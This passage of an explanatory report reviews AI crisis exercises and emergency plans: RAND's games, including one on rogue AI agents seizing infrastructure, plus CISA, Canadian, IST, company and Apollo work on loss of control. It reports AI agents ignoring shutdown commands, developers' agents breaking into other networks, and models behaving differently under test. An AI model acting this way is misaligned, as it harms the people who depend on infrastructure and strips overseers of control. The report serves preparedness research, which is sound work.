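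Readers of the announcement raised another problem with publishing all research. Somebody might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence no longer needs a giant data centre, and publication would give the method to everyone. One reader wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to the idea if there were enough political support. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would also have a problem, because if the US and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could use it without the other noticing. One person who had worked on *AI 2040* for months would rather restrict the supply of chips and let research continue more slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

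### Who decides what happens next

The facilitator makes the final decisions in the exercise. One player wished that the game could respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that it relied too much on the quick, ad hoc judgments the facilitator had time to make. Rolling dice only partly solves this problem, because somebody still has to choose the odds.

The AI Futures Project defends the exercise on the grounds that each player pursues the aims of one role, so the resulting story should contain fewer obvious missed opportunities. This is an advantage over an author working alone. But a reader objected that some leaders don't follow their incentives, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The group allows for such behaviour as long as the scenario gives a reason for it. In a game, a player must also be willing to make a president act out of pride.

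The group acknowledges another risk of written scenarios, which is that people tend to think an event is more likely once they can picture it in detail. Its remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points and look for policies that would work in most of them. So far, its two big scenarios differ in when superintelligence would arrive without intervention, 2027 in one and 2030 in the other. Both assume that AI research speeds up enormously once AIs do it themselves, so readers who doubt that would need a scenario without the speedup.

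## RAND's Day After AGI games: a national security council faces rogue AI agents

Nobody plays the AI in RAND's games, unlike in the AI Futures Project's exercise, where one person knows what the AI wants. Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet members and other senior officials who meet without the president and recommend what the president should do. The players discuss an AI crisis, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again. Robot Insurgency, the scenario about rogue AI agents, covers about a week.

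The games are based on a prediction that US policy on AGI will develop through crises. Smith and colleagues, who wrote up Robot Insurgency, doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. If they are right, it is worth finding out beforehand what officials will want to know and be able to do.

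### Two hours and two turns

RAND used the "Day After" format for nuclear crises in the early 1990s and later for attacks on computer networks. In the exercises behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior members of the national security community and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries worked through a hypothetical crisis together.

In the AI version, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The crisis happens in the near future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. The role-play is light. For example, whoever plays the Secretary of the Treasury should look after the Treasury's interests, but doesn't have to imitate a real secretary or stick to the department's line. An expert briefs the committee and answers questions. The members then discuss courses of action that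 their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a way forward. The crisis has usually worsened by the second turn. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so the committee's advice in the first turn doesn't determine what happens in the second. Smith and colleagues mention no dice or umpire to decide whether a countermeasure worked. The game therefore records what people argued about and asked for, but provides no evidence that the measures they requested would have helped.

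Note-takers listen for three things in the discussion: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are judgements on which the players' advice depended, such as who carried out an attack. Capabilities are things the players wished the government could do, such as analysing an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Playbooks are emergency plans, a subject RAND has since taken up in a separate report. The note-takers also record needs that players only implied. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes.

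RAND kept the format short so it could repeat the game with many different groups. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### A cyberattack with no known author

Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack on cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software), including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

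A week later, the committee meets again and learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals, and they don't communicate with anyone. They have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Its table of participants adds up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials made up the entire fourth group, while the third group had one current or former government staff member, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. The table shows no principals (very senior officials) in the third group, although Smith and colleagues write as though every group had included them.

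The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. RAND invited people whose offices worked on AI policy or might be affected by AGI, along with others who had shown an interest in the subject or whom its own experts recommended. So the fourth group somewhat resembled a real committee, while the third was more like a seminar.

### The attribution dilemma

All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who had attacked. The players' advice depended on the answer, as the table shows.

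| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

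These responses conflict. The United States can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking the Chinese government for close cooperation on its networks. Since China would be a partner in two of the three cases, most of the difficulty lies in determining whether China was responsible.

To illustrate the value of attribution with invented numbers, suppose that confronting China gains the United States 10 points if China is guilty and loses 20 if it is innocent, while cooperating loses 10 points if China is guilty and gains 20 if it is innocent. If the odds are even, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points for confrontation and 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5 for cooperation, so the committee should cooperate. If it could learn the truth first, it would confront a guilty China and gain 10 points or cooperate with an innocent one and gain 20, for an average of 15.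 Attribution is therefore worth 15 − 5 = 10 points, and the committee should wait for it only if waiting would lose it fewer than 10 points.

In every run, the players thought waiting was risky because more attacks might come in the following days. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. With the same invented numbers, the committee should confront China without waiting for proof once it thinks the probability of Chinese guilt is above two-thirds, and a frightened committee could convince itself of that fairly quickly.

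Players also wanted to know whose agent it was and whether the attack was intentional. An agent can carry out an attack its owner never ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a Chinese company had built the agents and lost control of them, the attack would have come from China, but Chinese engineers might be best able to stop it. Treating such an attack as an act of war would be a serious mistake.

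The scenario withheld the attacker's identity and the organisers invited players to discuss attribution, so it's unsurprising that all four groups did. Their agreement is weak evidence of how important attribution would be in other crises. The players' conclusion that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because they had to work that out from what they knew about diplomacy and war.

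### Steps worth taking whatever the cause

Players then looked for no-regret steps, meaning responses that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They came up with these:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command, control and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that could become dangerous.

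The label is a little too strong, because the government could still regret these steps even though they don't depend on who attacked. For example, isolating a data centre may also cut off a hospital or a payment system that relies on it. The players knew that emergency measures would have economic and social side effects but had no estimates of them, so they asked for some.

The steps also take different amounts of time. A government might isolate a data centre within hours if it knew which one and had the operator's help, but it can't do much to strengthen a country's water systems in a week. So players emphasised what the government would have to build before a crisis, including backup systems for finance, food and health care.

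### Why a targeted shutdown was out of reach

Players in every run wanted to switch off the dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. Shutting down everything would do enormous damage, so they needed to choose, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list names whole sectors of the economy, so it is little help for deciding which individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to take offline.

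Even with a better list, the government would need help from the companies that build, sell and operate these systems. Many of the robots may be imported, so some of those companies would be abroad. It was also unclear how to send the order. A machine that an AI agent already controls may ignore a command to switch off, so some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines. Two groups discussed such switches when reviewing what might have prevented the crisis, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker could also use a switch that lets the authorities stop every delivery robot in a city.

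One of the four groups also noticed that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn, so the committee might not be able to call the companies or trust the call. All the groups wanted to coordinate on a large scale with companies and other countries, but only one raised the need for secure communications, which is a good reason to run a scenario more than once.

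Players also expected to need the AI companies. To find the agents' weaknesses, somebody would have to capture copies and study them, and players thought the companies might be better at this than the government. Some wanted the government to have its own team, while others suggested an arrangement for bringing in the companies' experts at short notice. A government team would be expensive because the government would have to compete with the companies for staff. An arrangement with the companies would be quicker to set up, but the experts might have to investigate an agent their own company had made.

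In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area, including those people depend on. Every group also thought that cooperation with China would be vital and that a private channel for discussing rogue AI should be set up before it was needed. Because the agents were silent, players asked for research into what might motivate such a system and how to communicate with it.

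Players disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country would need for its recovery. In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan for continuing AI development during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defence. This could conflict with isolating data centres, since AI development depends on them.

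### Other crises with an uncertain attacker

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, uncertainty about the attacker restrained the players much less. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes RAND's report on six sessions held in 2025. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed. The United States has been using such flaws to get into Chinese networks, and it begins to lose access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and also Taiwan, just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive.

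Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access while it lasted, and some suggested trying to acquire the model itself. This was probably because waiting did definite harm in this game, since each day of delay left the United States with fewer ways into Chinese networks. But the comparison with Robot Insurgency is imperfect, because the players were different and the clues in Cyber Surprise made China the main suspect from the start.

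The Societal Warfare scenario makes attribution difficult in another way. China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety, and that then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack overlapped.

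A wrong answer could hurt the government's own citizens. Many of the protesters would have real grievances, and treating them as Chinese agents would confirm the distrust that China was exploiting. The players, who all had roles on a federal committee, also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the AI systems involved.

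RAND also reports that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may be true, but seven groups playing cabinet members can't establish it. The game includes no public that could believe or reject a message, so the claim has to come from the players' general knowledge or from the scenario.

An early warning system would be useful whatever the source of an attack, and players in a scenario about biological weapons made it their highest priority. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models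 or focus on the people likely to misuse them, but better biological surveillance would help in either case.

### Depending on the developer's account

In several scenarios, the government can't judge a model without asking the company that made it. This was especially awkward in three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each had 15 to 20 officials, or at least 45 in total, compared with 17 in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. The European exercises are therefore better evidence of how people in government think, at least in Europe.

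The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of a model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had no reliable way to assess the danger, so it depended on risk assessments that the developer volunteered and that might be biased. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting the government's own failure and damaging a company it considered a strategic asset. The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for deciding this.

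In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and published its weights. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch to the other model. Shamir and colleagues report that officials wanted an independent capacity to evaluate AI, and saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers. Funding and procurement could work with a company that wants government money, but a developer abroad that gives its model away has much less reason to cooperate.

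The company also had something to gain in Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025) that the players had to judge whether such technical claims were true. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Better information about the company's model would have settled whether its claim was true, but it probably wouldn't have resolved this disagreement.

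### Business and Civil Society

The Business and Civil Society scenario is set outside the White House. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, describes participants playing business and civil society leaders. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers both this scenario and another, Economic Crisis. It lists actual business and civil society leaders among the players, along with former officials, AI policy experts and think tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. The list doesn't mention staff of frontier developers as a separate group. A bank's chief executive knows what a large customer can demand of an AI company, but may know no more than a minister about what the company would do in an emergency.

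Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling very powerful AI could resist oversight, capture the political process and concentrate wealth. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier models themselves instead of relying on what developers report. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

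Much of the discussion was about work and money. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would then fall just as more people needed public support. RAND suggests that lawmakers approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect when job losses reach a set level. Like the escalation thresholds in the European exercises, this would leave a government with less to argue about during the crisis. Slowing the adoption of AI could protect jobs, but it could also mean falling behind China, and players found no easy way to resolve that tradeoff.

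In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine what companies could do without waiting for a government. They suggest that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes should have dedicated risk teams and formal routes for passing warnings upwards. They also suggest that these companies write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Major customers, investors and insurers could reward developers that take such precautions.

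Smaller companies could begin by naming a responsible executive, listing where they use AI, and making sure that a person can override it where the consequences are serious. These steps would have helped the committee in Robot Insurgency, whose members didn't know which machines were running or how to stop them. The weakness is that the steps would be voluntary, and Cibralic and colleagues chose them partly because they are feasible under existing law and market conditions.

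### Combining scenarios

RAND has also begun to combine games from different scenarios. One report synthesises 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, covering five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, Remote Control, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The report examines what players thought they would need if the public stopped accepting the authorities as legitimate, the economy became unstable and people lost technical control of AI. Combining scenarios is a sensible answer to the problem with attribution in Robot Insurgency, because if players ask for the same thing in an energy crisis and in a cyberattack, one storyline can't be the only reason. But RAND wrote all five scenarios and ran the discussions in the same general format, so the comparison might not reveal an assumption that the games share.

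The report on economic and societal impacts also covers 26 games, but a different set, run between April 2025 and May 2026. Some games probably appear in more than one report, because both reports include Business and Civil Society games from overlapping periods and RAND has published a separate report on Cyber Surprise. Adding the figures together would therefore probably overstate the amount of independent evidence.

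### Two hours of notes as evidence

In a two-hour game, 14 people have less than nine minutes each to speak on average, even if the briefings take no time. That is enough to object to a plan or ask who has the authority to carry it out, but not to work out a better one. The notes are therefore more useful as a list of questions than of solutions.

The games are quite good evidence of a gap when experienced players get stuck. If a former deputy secretary doesn't know how the government would shut down a fleet of infected robots, then either no procedure exists or it isn't well known at that level. These problems need different remedies. The next step would be to ask the agencies concerned, since players may not know about an existing plan, especially in the runs where nearly all of them were analysts.

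We can't tell from the notes how common an opinion is among officials. The players were volunteers whom RAND selected partly for their interest in AI, and officials who consider rogue AI far-fetched were probably less likely to volunteer. Smith and colleagues say whether a point came up in one, two or all four runs, which is more precise than the Intelligence Rising facilitators' phrase "most games". But they rarely indicate how many people in a group held a view, so a point that came up "in all exercises" could have come from only four people, one in each run.

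RAND's staff wrote the scenario, led the discussion, took the notes and decided which issues were important. Some also played, but the table of participants groups RAND's analysts with those from other organisations, so it doesn't show how many of the 33 were RAND's own. Smith and colleagues don't describe any test of whether a second analyst, working separately from the same notes, would have picked out the same issues. RAND could do this fairly easily, for instance by giving the notes to somebody who had not seen the game.

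RAND's claims for the method vary. Girven describes the runs as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. Smith and colleagues call their report "an initial view", but hope that enough runs of one scenario will eventually let them judge which policies are best. More runs would give a clearer picture of what such players prefer, but a policy that every group prefers could still fail.

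Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with a rapid means of attribution available from the start, or with better protected infrastructure. This would make the games more informative, because if players who know the attacker's identity still can't agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle. Smith and colleagues also propose giving players a finished playbook to criticise, which is probably a better use of two hours than asking them to write a new one.

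RAND funded Robot Insurgency with operating income and gifts. The donors include Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of them have funded work on the dangers of AI for years, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. RAND says on *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the web page of the group that runs the games, that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

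That assurance doesn't cover the choice of subject. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control because the harm could be so large, although they say it is unclear how it might come about. Donors who share that worry are more likely to pay for such a scenario than for one in which AI falls short of expectations. Still, some players of Robot Insurgency wanted the government to have its own team for analysing AI models, and the report on economic and societal impacts makes a similar recommendation. RAND paid for that report from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, so the donors are less likely to be the source of the idea.

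## Exercises and emergency plans of governments and companies

RAND's players repeatedly asked for plans that others would have to write, such as a procedure for shutting down dangerous machines. Some of the organisations that would need those plans have held their own exercises. One US agency used two exercises to prepare a playbook, which it then published. Exercises in Ottawa and Washington led to recommendations and further research. The AI companies seem to be rehearsing mainly for the political argument that would follow a disaster.

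### CISA's two exercises and its playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American infrastructure and government networks from attack. On 13 June 2024 it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several small firms that specialise in protecting AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies attended.

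The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's standing partnership with private companies, led an exercise about a cyberattack involving an AI system. Unlike RAND's players, who played cabinet members, the participants represented the organisations they worked for. They discussed how those organisations would share information and work together after the attack. CISA did not disclose the details of the incident at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It has since posted the scenario on its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

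An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system. The developer of a compromised system is a victim and has good reason to ask for help. It has far less reason to do so if its own agent breaks into somebody else's network, because it is then the source of the problem and may have to pay for the damage. Both cases require many of the same contacts and much of the same technical information.

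Clayton Romans, who helped run the partnership, told Axios that CISA had learned from the exercise whom to contact at the companies in an AI incident, and that the companies had learned whom to contact in government. This result is modest but useful. In the invented port game, the cyber director could have used a phone number for the developer's security chief, though it would have helped only if he had been willing to tell her what he knew.

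Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, later hosted a second CISA exercise. This time the players included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems, and they tested a draft of the playbook. In Bartels' terms, the first exercise explored a system and the second evaluated a plan. None of the other exercises in this section gave players a finished draft to criticise. About 150 specialists attended the two events, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first, unless many people went to both.

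In January 2025, CISA published the result as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. In it, CISA asks companies that develop, provide or adopt AI to voluntarily share information with it and its partners about incidents, such as intrusions, and about vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could allow an incident. CISA also explains what it may do with the information.

The exercises produced a usable but narrow plan. It covers disclosure, and it could speed up detection and containment if a warning from one company helps another find the same intruder. But because it is a voluntary guide, it can't give anyone the power to order a model shut down or make a company report something embarrassing. A company may, however, share a half-understood warning more readily if it doesn't have to make a formal report. Voluntary sharing works best when the company is the victim. Some legislatures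 have since created legal duties to report serious AI incidents, which matter most when the company is not the victim.

The playbook also predates the intrusions of 2026, in which the developers' own agents were the attackers. CISA promised to update it regularly. An obvious update would be to rerun the exercise with much the same participants, but with the attack coming from a test inside one of the participating companies. That company would then have a reason to withhold information.

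### Canada's scenario workshop

Canada's exercise was about what to prepare for over several years. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the workshop.

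The method was closer to Shell's scenario planning than to a wargame. Participants received a background paper in advance and discussed possible futures for AI up to 2030, partly in small groups. The organisers built these futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how close together they are. They chose the five scenarios below because each illustrates a danger they thought governments were neglecting. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

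| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Current level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their place in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
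| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

The exercise was useful partly because the scenarios require different responses. If AI stalls, a country mainly loses by adopting it too slowly, while in the second scenario it can lose by adopting AI so widely that people stop making important decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota try to address both risks by recommending that governments promote AI that people can control and identify areas, such as launching nuclear missiles, where they may need to limit it. That is sensible, but governments would still have to decide which systems people can control, and experts disagree about that.

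Three of the five responses depend on international cooperation, which Canada can't arrange by itself. The most advanced AI companies are mostly under American or Chinese jurisdiction. The two authors accept this and suggest that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should work out agreements those powers could join later. Their most demanding recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk to the world tolerable.

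The summary doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone there or of their employers, so it shouldn't be read as Canadian policy. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so we can't tell whether an intelligence official proposed the restriction on AGI or only listened to the discussion of it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and a starting point for more detailed planning. Their recommendations are mostly about preventing the worst futures, through arms control or checks on whoever controls a powerful AI. These recommendations would be little help to a Canadian official who learned one evening that an AI agent was spreading through the country's hospitals. The workshop wasn't designed for that, and it covered five futures in a day, which left little time to work out who would call whom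 in each.

### A suspected loss of control in a laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on new technologies. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of an AI system. Players took the roles of American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and of foreign governments, including China's.

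The organisers then made the situation worse with new information that pointed to foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and suggested that China might have discovered AGI. Players had to judge how reliable the intelligence was, how to contain the system, and what response would be lawful and proportionate. As in RAND's Robot Insurgency, they had to decide how to respond before they knew what had happened.

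In Robot Insurgency nobody knows who made the agents, but here the suspicion concerns a particular laboratory, whose staff could presumably say whether they had lost control of something. If the laboratory is American, the government's first step is to call it, and CISA's work on contacts would help. The government would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. If the laboratory is Chinese, there may be nobody to call, which is why RAND's players wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before a crisis.

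One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for reacting to any of these events. This was one participant's impression, and a plan could exist without his knowing about it, particularly if it were secret. He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered all the events. That is probably true, but no emergency plan covers everything. A hospital's fire plan can specify who calls the fire brigade and who can order an evacuation without predicting which room will burn. An AI plan could similarly assign responsibilities without predicting the scenario.

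The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that current ways of responding to crises may not be able to cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, but the simulation's organisers had written that speed and ambiguity into the scenario. The institute planned to use the players' discussions in its research on loss of control and human oversight, and didn't present the simulation as a test of an existing government plan.

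### How companies prepare for the aftermath

AI companies have also begun to rehearse, though most of what is publicly known about this concerns politics. Maria Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they thought a major event would come within six to twelve months.

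An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company conducts preparedness exercises in which teams discuss a range of possible scenarios. The spokesperson said these are "not treated as inevitable" and are meant to help the company prepare for a variety of circumstances, but did not say whether teams also practise the technical work, such as finding every copy of an escaped agent. Anthropic declined to comment.

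According to Curi, the planning includes a search for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Smith and colleagues at RAND also expect AI policy to develop through crises. The companies appear to have made the same forecast and concluded that they should have their proposals ready.

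This has some merit. A legislature that has to act within weeks may pass whatever text is available, and the companies know best how a given rule would affect their systems. For example, a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI has support from both parties and from some in the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, and nobody could turn off models whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. It would be better for Congress to hear this before it votes.

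The objection is that the companies would be advising lawmakers on how to punish them. After an attack by an escaped agent, a legislature might consider liability, a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Some Democrats already support a pause or a ban, and Curi reports that the industry's planners assume Democrats will move quickly against AI after the midterm elections of November 2026. A company that may have caused the disaster would have an interest in a milder law. Companies could reduce suspicion by publishing their proposals now, while others have time to examine them calmly.

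Assigning blame could be hard even when investigators know a lot about the attack. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used AI tools, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find somewhere to sell it. A law that holds the developer responsible would have to specify which developer is responsible for which part of the crime.

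In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling the idea "far-fetched". He may be right, but the companies could use the same exercises to prepare for a much smaller attack. The insiders' forecast of six to twelve months can be checked by October 2027.

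Outside assessors had earlier found the companies' technical preparations weak. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) covers ratings by two nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, and said that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. SaferAI also scored Anthropic highest, at 35 out of 100. The ratings date from July 2025, and the companies have changed their safety rules since, so they are better evidence of the companies' preparations then than of their current ones.

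### Two proposals for emergency planning

Two research groups have tried to work out what an emergency plan for AI should contain. RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) follows the course of an incident, dividing the work into detection, escalation and containment. Escalation means passing a warning up to people who can declare an emergency.

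Detecting loss of control currently depends on the developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Somani and colleagues want governments and companies to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. They also want governments to track large amounts of computing power and protect employees who report dangers.

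The clearest gap is in escalation. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks don't agree on how to escalate incidents. The researchers recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. They also call for fast, flexible containment measures, because ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

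Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, begins with how bad an incident is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, place cases of loss of control on two scales. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. As Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains, the team reviewed 130 works and took 12 concrete scenarios from them to place on these scales. The result is three degrees:

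- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

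The scale helps because people define "loss of control" differently. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would include cases where an AI system merely departs from its operators' rules. Other definitions require that nobody has a clear way to regain control. People using the bill's definition could report losses of control often, while waiting until the stricter definition is met might mean reporting one too late. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms could make people sceptical of the whole danger.

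The middle degree is too wide for an emergency plan. It covers everything from an event just large enough to concern the national government to one that kills a large part of humanity before somebody stops it, and these would need different people in charge with very different powers. The top degree needs no response plan because nobody would be left to respond, so all of the work on it has to happen beforehand.

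Most of Apollo's practical advice is about what people let a model do, because researchers can't yet say reliably which abilities make a model dangerous. Stix and colleagues consider the setting in which a system works, the tools and connections it has, and what it is authorised to do with them. Suppose that a water company uses an AI agent to plan repairs. The setting is critical infrastructure, so a mistake could be serious. The agent needs to see pressure readings, but it probably doesn't need a connection to the pumps. If it has one anyway, the company can at least limit it to reading the pump settings. The company can take these precautions without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy.

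Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last, because companies and armies will have strong reasons to give AI more access. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Every later change to the systems or their uses would then bring another chance of disaster. If the annual chance stayed at 2 percent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But if safety work halved the annual chance every year, the total would stay below 4 percent however long people waited. The disagreement is about whether safeguards can improve faster than the systems and their access grow, and Apollo's argument doesn't settle that.

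### When to declare an emergency

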